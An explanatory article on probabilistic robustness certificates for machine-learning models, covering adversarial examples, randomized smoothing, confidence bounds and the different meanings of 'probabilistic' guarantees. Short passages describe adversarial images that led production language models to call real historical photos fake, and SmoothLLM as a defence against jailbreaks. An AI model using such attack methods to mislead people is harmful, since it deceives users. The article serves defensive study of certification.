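# Probabilistic robustness certificates: chance in the noise, worst case over attacks

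## Attacks, certificates and added noise

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's answer on a given input stays the same under every change of a stated kind, such as every change to a photograph below a certain size. Researchers developed certificates because attackers can craft tiny changes that make a model answer wrongly. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others hold with a high probability, such as 99.9%, because the defender computes them from random samples. These still cover every change of the stated kind, including the worst one. Researchers also call looser guarantees "probabilistic", such as that most random changes to an input do no harm, or that failures are rare when averaged over many inputs.

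### Adversarial examples and the attack set

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, usually an ordinary input that has been altered slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and changed each colour value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images, a person sees no difference between the two.

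Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering each value in the image would increase the network's error, then moved each value one small step in that direction. Networks add up weighted inputs, so many tiny changes accumulate. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have average size m, a well-chosen step of size ε in every input shifts the unit's sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so a step of 0.007 in each can shift the sum by about 1,050m. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum by zero on average, because the increases and decreases cancel.

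An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The attacker's changes are often invisible, but *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition does not require this.

The weakness persists in current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255, and asked six production models whether the pictures were authentic. The share of queries in which a model called the events fake ranged from 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview). The attackers had no access to the inner workings of these models, so they computed the changes on publicly available image encoders and relied on the same changes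 fooling the production models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

Anyone who wants to prove something about attacks must first say which attacks. The attack set is the collection of all changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make to an input. For images, a common choice is the Euclidean ball of radius r. If x is the image written as a list of numbers, the ball contains every image x̃ with

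‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r,

where the left-hand side is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by a single step already takes a radius of about 1.5. Other attack sets cap the change to each value separately, as the panda attack did.

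Text needs a different measure, because an attacker can't add 0.007 to a letter. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses the number of characters that an attacker must replace, insert or delete to turn one text into another. With a limit of one edit, the attack set around "great film" contains every text one edit away, such as "treat film", "grat film" and "greatt film".

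### Testing a defence and proving a certificate

The obvious way to evaluate a defence is to attack it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, and its error rate against their own single-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result covers only one attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that attackers then replaced the single step with many smaller ones, defenders answered with a new training method, and attackers defeated that too. Many defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which someone designs to beat a particular defence, knowing how it works. As Cohen and colleagues observe, when one attack finds no adversarial example, another might still find one.

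A certificate replaces the search with a proof. In the notation of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, it is a yes-or-no rule for a model f and a radius r:

cert(x) = 1 implies f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ in the attack set around x.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case guarantee. It holds even against attacks not yet invented, if they stay inside the set. Testing every member of the set is rarely feasible. Even a single edit to a long text can produce tens of thousands of variants, and each would need its own run of the model.

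A certificate proves that the model's answer is stable, but a method may fail to issue one either because an adversarial example exists or because the method is too crude to rule one out. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on the number of inputs where the model is robust, and successful attacks give an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and a certification method certifies 50, the model is robust on at least 50 images and at most 70. The status of the remaining 20 is unknown.

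The defender usually doesn't know whether an input has been tampered with, and computes the certificate around the input as received. This works for the Euclidean ball because distance is symmetric. If the received image lies within r of the original, the original lies within r of the received image, so a certificate of radius r guarantees that both get the same class. Some attack sets lack this symmetry. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that if an attacker can only insert words, the defender must certify against deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original text.

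### Deterministic and probabilistic verification

Deterministic methods compute limits on what the network can output. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest, gives every input value a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. If an attacker can change two inputs, 0.5 and 0.2, by up to 0.1 each, the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit that computes twice the first minus the second must then output between 0.5 (2 × 0.4 − 0.3) and 1.1 (2 × 0.6 − 0.1). If that output is the winning class's lead over its only rival, the lead stays positive for every allowed change, so the prediction is certified.

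The ranges widen as they pass through more layers. Suppose one layer copies a value between 0.4 and 0.6 into two units and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but the interval rule treats the copies as independent and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can exceed the winning class's lead.

Another deterministic approach bounds how fast the output can change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute the most that each layer of a text classifier can magnify a change, then multiply these factors to bound how much one edit can alter the predicted class's lead. Dividing the lead by that bound and rounding down gives the number of edits guaranteed not to change the prediction. On a dataset of news articles, 38.80% of the texts were classified correctly with a proof that one edit could not change the prediction, and 13.93%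 with a proof for two edits.

Exact answers are possible in principle, but they are hard to compute. A complete method, which fails to certify an input only when an adversarial example exists, must solve an NP-complete problem, and the known algorithms can take time exponential in the network's size. Faster methods give looser bounds. Deterministic methods also need the model's architecture and parameters, and in 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe them as typically limited to smaller models.

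Probabilistic methods run the model many times on randomly altered copies of the input, without tracing the network's interior, and draw a statistical conclusion that has some chance of error. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), defines where this chance may enter. If the attack set around an input contains an adversarial example, a deterministic verifier must answer "not verified", while a probabilistic verifier must do so with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The probabilistic verifier's randomness must also be independent of the input.

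The 99.9% therefore refers to runs of the verifier. If it ran repeatedly on the same vulnerable input, with fresh random numbers each time, it would falsely certify that input in at most one run in a thousand on average. A single successful attack makes an input vulnerable, so the verifier must almost always refuse to certify it, even if 99.9% of attacks fail. Refusal is never an error under this definition, so a useless verifier that always answered "not verified" would satisfy it. Li and colleagues also require the prediction to match the true label, whereas most work on sampling-based certificates requires only that the model's prediction stay the same.

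Here alpha always means the probability that the guarantee holds, so the survey's example has alpha = 0.999. An alpha-probable certificate comes from a procedure that, with probability at least alpha, makes no false claim about the attack set. Many papers instead use alpha for the probability that the guarantee fails, including *Robust Privacy* (2026) and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which states a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − α. Figures from such papers appear below as failure probabilities. Zargarbashi and colleagues use alpha for a different quantity, a share of wrongly approved inputs, averaged over many inputs.

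### Randomized smoothing and confidence bounds

Randomized smoothing is the main probabilistic method. It turns any existing model, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class the base classifier is most likely to choose when random noise is added to the input. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds independent random noise to every colour value of each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and takes a vote. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. A theorem converts the winner's vote share into a certified radius. This certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier on its own. The theorem requires no assumptions about the base classifier's design, so the method works with very large networks.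 Variants also exist for text, such as *CERT-ED* (2024), which derives a smoothing certificate that covers every text within a given number of edits of the original.

The theorem requires the true vote share, which is the probability that the base classifier picks the winning class under random noise. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from samples. A confidence bound accounts for the possible error in this estimate.

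Suppose that someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and gets ten heads. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 attempts, and a coin biased towards tails does it less often still. A person who declares "this coin favours heads" only after ten heads out of ten will therefore make a false declaration with probability below 0.001, whatever the coin. The same reasoning gives a number. After n heads in n tosses, the lower confidence bound on the probability of heads is

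(1 − alpha)^(1/n).

With alpha = 0.999, ten straight heads give a lower bound of 0.501, a hundred give 0.933 and 100,000 give 0.99993. Mixed results give weaker bounds. For example, 90 heads in 100 tosses give a bound of only about 0.775, well below the observed 0.90. The coin's bias is fixed, and only the tosses are random. The computed bound will exceed the true probability in at most one series of tosses in a thousand.

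In smoothing, a base classifier labels many noisy copies of an input. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to guess which class it picks most often, then draw 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower bound on how often it picks that class. Reusing the first sample could inflate the bound for a class that led by luck. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius. Otherwise, it abstains. An unlucky draw can still make the bound too high and the radius too large, and they set the probability of this failure at 0.001. When the bound is correct, the theorem covers every change within the radius at once.

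Even a correct certificate guarantees only that the output will not change. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with a constant score of 0.75. It has a certificate for every input but is wrong most of the time. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius. This can be much lower than the share certified. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied smoothing to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and could certify 70.06% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but certified accuracy was 56.08%.

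## What an alpha-probable certificate promises

The procedure that issues alpha-probable certificates can issue a false one, meaning one that covers an attack that changes the output. The formal definition limits the probability of this mistake.

### The formal definition

Let x be an input, and let ω stand for the certification noise, all the random values that the defender draws in one run of the procedure. The procedure either abstains or returns a class c and an attack set S, such as all images within a distance R of x. Write g for the classifier under test. The procedure issues alpha-probable certificates if, for every input x,

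Pr_ω[ the procedure returns c and S, and g(x̃) ≠ c for some x̃ in S ] ≤ 1 − alpha.

The phrase "for some x̃ in S" is inside the brackets, so the bound applies to the whole set at once. In smoothing, R depends on the noise, so two runs on the same image usually return slightly different sets.

The name is not standard. Li and colleagues speak of probabilistic verification, and Cohen and colleagues of high-probability guarantees.

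The noise can be in the calculation of the bound instead of the input. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) bound the damage that the worst attack can do to an ordinary, noise-free network. Part of their bound is the sum of the absolute values of a long list of numbers, and finding every number takes a separate pass through the network for each input value. To save work, they estimate this sum. They multiply the numbers by random draws from a Cauchy distribution, add up the products, repeat this (50 times in most experiments) and take the median absolute value of the results. They use this estimate in training and can compute the exact bound afterwards. A different estimator turns the same random sums into a bound that holds with high probability, and a certificate based on it is alpha-probable.

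The defender must also decide what to certify before looking at the noise samples. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) requires the defender to fix the certified event independently of the samples, unless the confidence bound covers all candidate events together. If a defender with alpha = 0.999 runs the procedure ten times on a vulnerable image and keeps the most favourable result, the chance of a false certificate can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid a similar problem by choosing a threshold with one batch of noise and checking it with a fresh batch.

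### Three similar statements

Say that an attack succeeds on ω if the procedure, run with noise ω, issues a certificate that covers the attack and the attack changes the output. Otherwise it fails on ω. For a fixed attack set S, three different guarantees could each carry the label "99% robust":

- (A) Pr_ω[ every attack in S fails on ω ] ≥ alpha. With probability at least alpha over the noise, all attacks fail.
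- (B) For every attack a in S, Pr_ω[ a fails on ω ] ≥ alpha. Each attack, taken on its own, fails with probability at least alpha.
- (C) Pr[ a fails ] ≥ alpha when a is a random draw from a stated distribution over S. Most attacks fail.

Statement A defines an alpha-probable certificate. It implies B because whenever every attack fails, any particular attack fails too, so the probability that a particular attack fails is at least the probability that they all fail.

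B does not imply A. Suppose the noise comes from one of 100 equally likely seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random values. The set contains 100 attacks, and attack i succeeds only on seed i. Each attack fails on 99 of the 100 seeds, so B holds at 99%. But every seed has one attack that succeeds on it, so the attacks never all fail together, and A holds with probability 0.

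Other arrangements of the same 100 successes among the 10,000 pairs of attack and seed give different answers. The table shows the highest alpha at which each statement holds, with all attacks equally likely in C.

| Which attacks succeed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack i, on seed i only | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Every attack on seed 1, none on the other seeds | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Attack 1 on every seed, no other attack on any | 0% | 0% | 99% |

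C is 99% each time because it depends only on the total number of successes. The last row also shows that C does not imply B, because one attack that always works makes little difference to an average over 100 attacks.

When there are few attacks, a strong enough version of B implies A. If each of K attacks succeeds with probability at most p, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most Kp. To get A at 99% for 100 attacks with this bound, each attack would have to fail with probability 99.99%. The bound doesn't help with images because there are too many possible attacks. Moving each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 picture by at most one step up or down gives up to 3^150,528 pictures, a number with more than 71,000 digits. A proof of A therefore needs an argument that covers all attacks together. Smoothing provides one, because a single correct estimate of the vote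 share protects against every attack within the radius.

Researchers use the word "probabilistic" for all three statements. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse), has a guarantee of type B. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out, if a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability p, the defence blocks the attack with probability

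Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) counts the ways to choose t copies out of N. With p = 0.9 and five copies, this comes to 99.1%. The calculation is for one given prompt, and it assumes that the attack breaks once a certain number of characters in its added text change. It does not bound the chance that some other prompt would have got past the same random changes.

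*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls its version of this figure a probabilistic certificate. It replaces the assumption about a breaking point with a curve fitted to measured attack success rates, which fall as more characters change. The curve differs between models, kinds of attack and ways of altering the text, so each combination needs its own fit. The figure depends on new attacks behaving like the measured ones, an assumption that an alpha-probable certificate does not need.

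*PROVEN* (2018) uses "probabilistic certificate" for a guarantee of type C, in which the change to the input is itself random, for example Gaussian noise. On small networks, at a confidence level of 99.99%, it certifies perturbations up to 78.9% larger than worst-case certificates do. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) requires that random noise cause a misclassification with at most a small permitted probability. For language models, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives conditions under which a randomly perturbed example is classified correctly with at least a stated probability. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022) warn that high-probability certificates of this sort "may completely fail in the presence of adversaries".

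A type C guarantee can contain a second probability, because the share of harmful perturbations usually has to be estimated from samples. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists a definition that bounds the probability that more than a share κ of perturbations cause an error. If κ is 1% and the bound is 0.1%, the defender can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of perturbations cause an error. The 99.9% comes from sampling, as it does in an alpha-probable certificate, but this guarantee still allows up to one perturbation in a hundred to succeed.

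### Who moves first

A defender needs A if the attacker sees the noise before choosing an attack; otherwise B is enough. When the attacker chooses before the noise is drawn, B limits the success rate of whichever attack they choose. Choosing at random among several attacks doesn't help, since their average success rate stays within the same limit. An attacker who sees the noise first can pick an attack that works on that draw, and only A limits how often such an attack exists.

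If there are 100 equally likely seeds and attack i succeeds only on seed i, an attacker who chooses an attack before seeing the seed wins 1% of the time, while one who sees the seed first wins every time. Partial knowledge gives a success rate in between. If the seeds are numbered 00 to 99 and the attacker learns only the last digit, ten seeds remain possible and he wins 10% of the time.

Computer scientists met this problem much earlier, in randomized algorithms for computers that share a resource. In *Proving Probabilistic Correctness Statements*, Saias writes ω for an algorithm's random choices and has a separate adversary decide the order in which the competing programs take their steps. An algorithm is correct if, for every permitted adversary, a good outcome has at least a stated probability. This has the form of B, except that the adversary is a strategy that may respond to what it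 has observed so far. Saias proves correctness by replacing the good outcome, step by step, with events that are no more likely, until one remains that depends on ω alone. The probability of that event follows from the known distribution of the random choices, whatever the adversary does.

Saias's case study was an algorithm by Rabin in which programs draw lottery numbers and the highest number wins access. Rabin had claimed that each of m competitors wins a round with probability at least about 2/(3m), whatever the adversary does. Saias found two flaws. The number of competitors is settled only when the round ends, which lets an adversary who controls the order of steps shut any program out. The adversary can also exploit lottery numbers from earlier rounds, which can remain in use. Kushilevitz and Rabin later repaired the algorithm by holding the competition before the round it decides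 and by clearing the old values.

Alpha-probable certificates depend on timing in the same way, though less obviously. Their definition has the form of A for the attacks around a given input, but only the form of B for the inputs themselves. A false certificate is improbable for each x, but the definition does not bound the probability that one draw of noise would produce a false certificate for some input. If a defender certifies an untouched photograph and publishes the result, the attacker may study the certificate and even the noise behind it, but neither helps him within the certified radius if the certificate is true. If the defender certifies whatever image arrives, the attacker can influence which input is certified, so he must choose before the noise is drawn. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore let the attacker know the model's parameters, the clean input and the procedure, while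 the defender draws fresh noise for every query after the attacker has chosen. Leaked or reused noise would break that condition.

The deployed classifier also needs noise, because nobody can evaluate the ideal smoothed classifier exactly. It takes a smaller sampled vote for each query. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure keeps the probability of this vote disagreeing with the ideal classifier at or below a chosen limit. If that limit and the certificate's failure probability are both 0.001, an attack within the radius has at most a 0.002 chance of drawing a wrong class. The classifier may also abstain. An attacker can force frequent abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie within the certified radius, and the certificate does not rule this out.

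The noise used to study a smoothed classifier can follow a different distribution from the noise that defines it. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) probes the base classifier with several kinds of noise to learn more about it, without changing the smoothed classifier.

For some systems, the certified claim itself includes noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* deals with controllers that act in many steps and use random noise as they run. The defender uses sampled runs without an attack to compute a lower bound on the probability of a chosen event, then applies a formula that reduces this bound to allow for the worst perturbation within a budget. For example, a bound of 0.99 falls to about 0.91 when the budget corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. The certified claim is that the event has at least that probability over the noise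 in the run, against every perturbation within the budget. This claim has the form of B, and there is a separate chance that it is false because the original bound is estimated from samples.

### Two common misreadings

Cullen and colleagues warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks. Two misunderstandings are especially easy with smoothing.

The majority vote is over copies of the same input, each with random noise added. The procedure tries no attacks, so a majority does not mean that most attacks failed. For a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical noisy copy is a distance of about 194 from the original. The certified radius is often around 1 or less, so practically all the copies lie far outside the attack set.

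A divided vote can still support a guarantee against every attack within some radius, and at a given noise level, a larger vote share gives a larger radius. At the noise level used here, Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a radius of about 0.13 if 60% of noisy copies get the winning class and about 1.16 if 99% do. In the first case, 40% of the copies get some other label, yet no attack shorter than about 0.13 changes the smoothed classifier's answer.

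A 99.9% certificate means that the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate, not that 0.1% of attacks succeed. If the certificate is true, no attack in the set succeeds, but if it is false, anywhere from one attack to nearly all may work. Suppose the base classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "cat" 49.9% of the time and "dog" 50.1% of the time. An unlucky sample could contain so many cats that the procedure certifies "cat", even though the smoothed classifier's true answer is "dog" for the unaltered picture and may be "dog" for most or all of the pictures nearby. In the table of seeds and attacks, this failure resembles the second row, where all the successes fall on one bad seed.

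A certificate can still be true when the vote share is overestimated. The theorem allows for the worst base classifier that could produce a given vote share, and the actual classifier may be more stable. The failure probability of 0.001 is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false certificates.

### After the draw

Once the defender has drawn the noise and issued a certificate, its claim is either true or false, depending on whether any attack in the set changes the smoothed classifier's answer. The 99.9% describes the procedure, just as an error rate describes a medical test even though each patient either has the disease or doesn't.

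A medical test that rarely gives false alarms can still produce mostly false alarms if almost nobody has the disease, and the same can happen with a certifier. Suppose only 1,000 of a million inputs are robust, and the procedure certifies all of them. If it also falsely certifies each of the 999,000 vulnerable inputs with probability 0.001, it issues about 999 false certificates, so about half of all its certificates are wrong. The definition permits this because it limits the probability of a false certificate on each run, not the share of issued certificates that are false. That share is small when certificates are common. If 70.06% of inputs receive one, as in Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, and the failure probability is 0.001, false certificates would on average make up at most about 0.14% of those issued.

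The chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of vulnerable inputs. With a failure probability of 0.1% per input and independent noise, 1,000 vulnerable inputs produce at most one false certificate on average, but the probability of at least one can reach 63%. A defender who wants a 99.9% chance that all the certificates in the batch are true can set the failure probability for each input to one in a million. Cohen and colleagues don't correct their headline results this way. They call their certified accuracies "approximate" and show that the difference is negligible when the failure probability is small.

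Showing that a particular certificate is false also takes statistical care. An attacker might find a nearby image on which a sampled vote returns another class, but the vote could have gone the wrong way by chance. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), discussing a reported attack on smoothing certificates, notes that anyone who tries enough candidate images should expect to get "lucky" with the randomness eventually. A convincing counterexample needs a wide enough margin between the two classes that a confidence bound also establishes the ideal classifier's answer on the attacked image.

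### Where chance can enter

Certificates against the same kind of attack can differ in where the chance comes from. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes smoothing as a defense against tampering with training data, and where such a certificate relies on sampled noise, it has the form of A. Taheri and Zamani, in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, also consider poisoned training data, but they place the chance in the training process, which they model as a system that moves randomly from step to step.

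Chance can also enter through the inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* uses a random sample of inputs to derive high-probability lower bounds on robustness across the whole input space. Zargarbashi and colleagues' less compute-intensive certificates carry a marginal guarantee, which limits wrong approvals on average over inputs. Their formula takes the worst attack in the set for each input, as a worst-case guarantee does, and then averages the result over inputs. The attacker must choose that attack before the noise is drawn, as in B.

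| Where chance enters | What the guarantee limits | Example | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification noise | The probability that a run issues a certificate which any attack in the set violates | Cohen and colleagues; Wong and colleagues | The rare false certificate; attacks outside the set; attackers who know the noise before they choose the input |
| Attack | The share of random perturbations that change the output | *PROVEN* | Perturbations that someone designs, even if they work every time |
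| Input, as an average | The rate of wrong approvals over many inputs | Zargarbashi and colleagues | Any particular input or class; a change in the kind of inputs that arrive |
| Input, as a sample | The probability that bounds drawn from the sample are wrong | *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* | An unrepresentative sample; inputs from a different source |
| Training | The probability that poisoned data lead training to an unsafe model | Taheri and Zamani | The individual training run that turns out badly; poisoning outside the assumed set |

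## The case for leaving chance only in the noise

Researchers who confine chance to the certification noise want guarantees that cover every attack in the set and can be computed for large models. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019, exact verification had reached networks with at most about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and no deterministic method had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. Sampling avoids this size limit because it only requires running the model. The defender has to accept a small failure probability, but can choose how small, and the guarantee still covers every attack in the set. Cohen and colleagues argue that this turns robust classification into the "comparably solved domain of supervised learning", since the remaining task is to train a base classifier that classifies noisy inputs well.

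### The smoothing theorem

Let f be the base classifier, x the input and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. On noisy copies of x, f returns class A most often, with probability p_A, and class B second most often, with probability p_B.

An attacker adds a change δ of Euclidean length ‖δ‖ to x, so the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. The smoothed classifier still returns A if A remains the most likely class there. A neural network's decision regions are too complicated to trace, so the proof considers every classifier with vote shares p_A and p_B at x and finds the one that the attack hurts most.

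Suppose that noisy copies can land in four regions, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% before the attack and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% after it. Class A starts with 70% of the vote. If f returns A in the first two regions, the attack cuts A's share to 30%. If f returns A in the first, third and fourth regions, which also add up to 70% before the attack, A's share rises to 80%. In general, the worst classifier assigns points to A in order of their ratio of new to old probability, lowest first, until A holds p_A of the old probability. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, guarantees that this rule minimizes A's share after the attack.

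For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is

exp(a δᵀz + b), with a = 1/σ² and b constant.

The ratio depends on z only through δᵀz, which measures how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The worst region for A is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack.

Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. A half-space that holds p_A of the original copies has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, measured in the direction of the attack. The attack moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖ towards that boundary, which leaves A with a share of

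Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

No base classifier with the same p_A can do worse. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, for example, an attack of length 0.25 can reduce A's share to 63% but no further. The same argument in reverse shows that B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead while the first expression exceeds the second, and rearranging gives ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

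The result still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, so a defender can use estimates. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Two earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same vote shares. Cohen and colleagues show that their radius, R, is the largest anyone can prove without knowing more about f. For any attack longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed version changes its answer under that attack.

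### From most noise to every attack

The base classifier may have an adversarial example very close to x, but if the region of wrong answers around it is small, few noisy copies of x land there and the vote barely changes. To change the smoothed classifier's answer, an attacker has to shift the whole cloud of copies until a different class wins. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when the shift δ is short. The overlap depends on the length of δ and not on its direction, so one vote count at x bounds the effect of shifts in every direction.

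The noise also has to be large. A typical noisy copy lies much further from x than any certified attack, but along any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, whatever the input's dimension. The noisy copies therefore vary along the attacker's direction by about the size of the attack, even though the defender doesn't know that direction. Random perturbations only as long as the attack would reveal much less, because in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image they almost never cross a half-space boundary that an attacker could reach.

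If the base classifier gets 99% of noisy copies right, it can still fail on a deliberately designed perturbation, but no attack shorter than 2.33σ can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

### From samples to a certificate

To estimate p_A, Cohen and colleagues count the number k of n fresh noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the class that was most common in the first, smaller sample. The lower bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more successes in n tries is 0.001. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and when k = n it reduces to the formula for a coin that always lands heads. Because all the remaining probability could belong to one rival class, the procedure returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

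This assumption can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. With σ = 0.5, if the top class has 60% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simplified one gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single class, so the reduction tends to be small.

Guessing the wrong class from the first sample does not increase the risk of a false certificate. A class that isn't the true winner has a share of at most one half, so the procedure can certify it only if the bound is too high, and the 0.001 limit already covers that case. This calculation assumes exact arithmetic and properly random noise.

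With σ = 0.5, a failure probability of 0.001 and 100,000 samples, the lower bound is 0.99993 if all the copies agree. Φ⁻¹ of this is 3.81, so R is about 1.91. If 99,000 agree, the bound is 0.989 and R is about 1.15, so the radius is 40% smaller when 1% of the copies disagree. If only 50,400 agree, the bound falls below one half and the procedure abstains.

The number of samples also changes the radius:

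| Noisy copies | R if all agree | R if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 1.16 |

When all copies agree, using ten times as many adds only about 0.3 to the radius at the larger sample sizes. When 99% agree, the radius approaches a ceiling of 1.16 as the number of copies grows, and 10,000 copies give about 95% of it.

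Requiring a much lower failure probability reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples, lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82 if all copies agree, and by about 0.01 if 99% agree. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to the failure probability. This helps the case for sampling, because a defender who is uneasy about a 0.1% chance of error can make it a thousand times smaller without running the model more often.

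### The vote at test time

When the deployed system takes its own sampled vote, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the counts of the two leading classes. It returns the leader if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most 0.001, and otherwise abstains. When only two classes receive votes, the leader needs at least 67 votes out of 100, or about 5,165 out of 10,000.

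In their ImageNet test with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per prediction and labelled 65% of the images correctly. At that setting, it mostly abstained on images that the smoothed classifier would have labelled wrongly.

For a single query, the 0.001 chance of a false certificate and the 0.001 chance of a wrong vote give a total chance of error of at most 0.002. An attacker who resubmits the same image gets another chance at a wrong vote each time, but not at a false certificate if the defender certified the image only once. Over m submissions, the chance of at least one error is therefore at most 0.001 + 0.001m.

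That limit is far too pessimistic for attacks that stop well short of the radius. If the certificate's bound is correct, the certified class keeps a share of at least Φ((R − ‖δ‖)/σ) under an attack of length ‖δ‖. With σ = 0.5, that share is at least 57.9% for an attack that stops 0.1 short of R. A vote of 10,000 copies then practically always returns the certified class, while a vote of 100 copies may abstain most of the time. A defender who claims a radius of R − 0.1 and runs the model 10,000 times per query can therefore rule out most forced abstentions too. Cohen and colleagues suggest proving a version of the theorem with such a margin built in.

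### Random projections

In the method of Wong and colleagues, which uses random draws to calculate the bound, the attack set lets every input value change by at most a fixed amount ε. If an output adds up the inputs with weights ν₁, ν₂ and so on, the worst attack moves each input in whichever direction does harm, and shifts the output by

ε(|ν₁| + |ν₂| + …).

For deep networks, which aren't weighted sums, Wong and colleagues derive a cautious bound on the worst attack, and this bound contains sums of this kind. The time and memory needed to compute the sums exactly grow with the square of the number of hidden units, the network's internal computing elements. In a test on a single layer, the exact method ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 units, while random estimates handled 4.2 million in under a second.

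The estimates work because of a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If each number in a list is multiplied by an independent Cauchy draw and the products are added, the total has the same distribution as one Cauchy draw multiplied by the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 3 and −4, that sum is 7, so the spread of the totals over repeated draws gives an estimate of the 7.

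An underestimate could lead to a false certificate, so for the high-probability version, Wong and colleagues enlarge the geometric mean of the absolute results by a safety margin. A known inequality bounds the probability that the enlarged figure is still too low.

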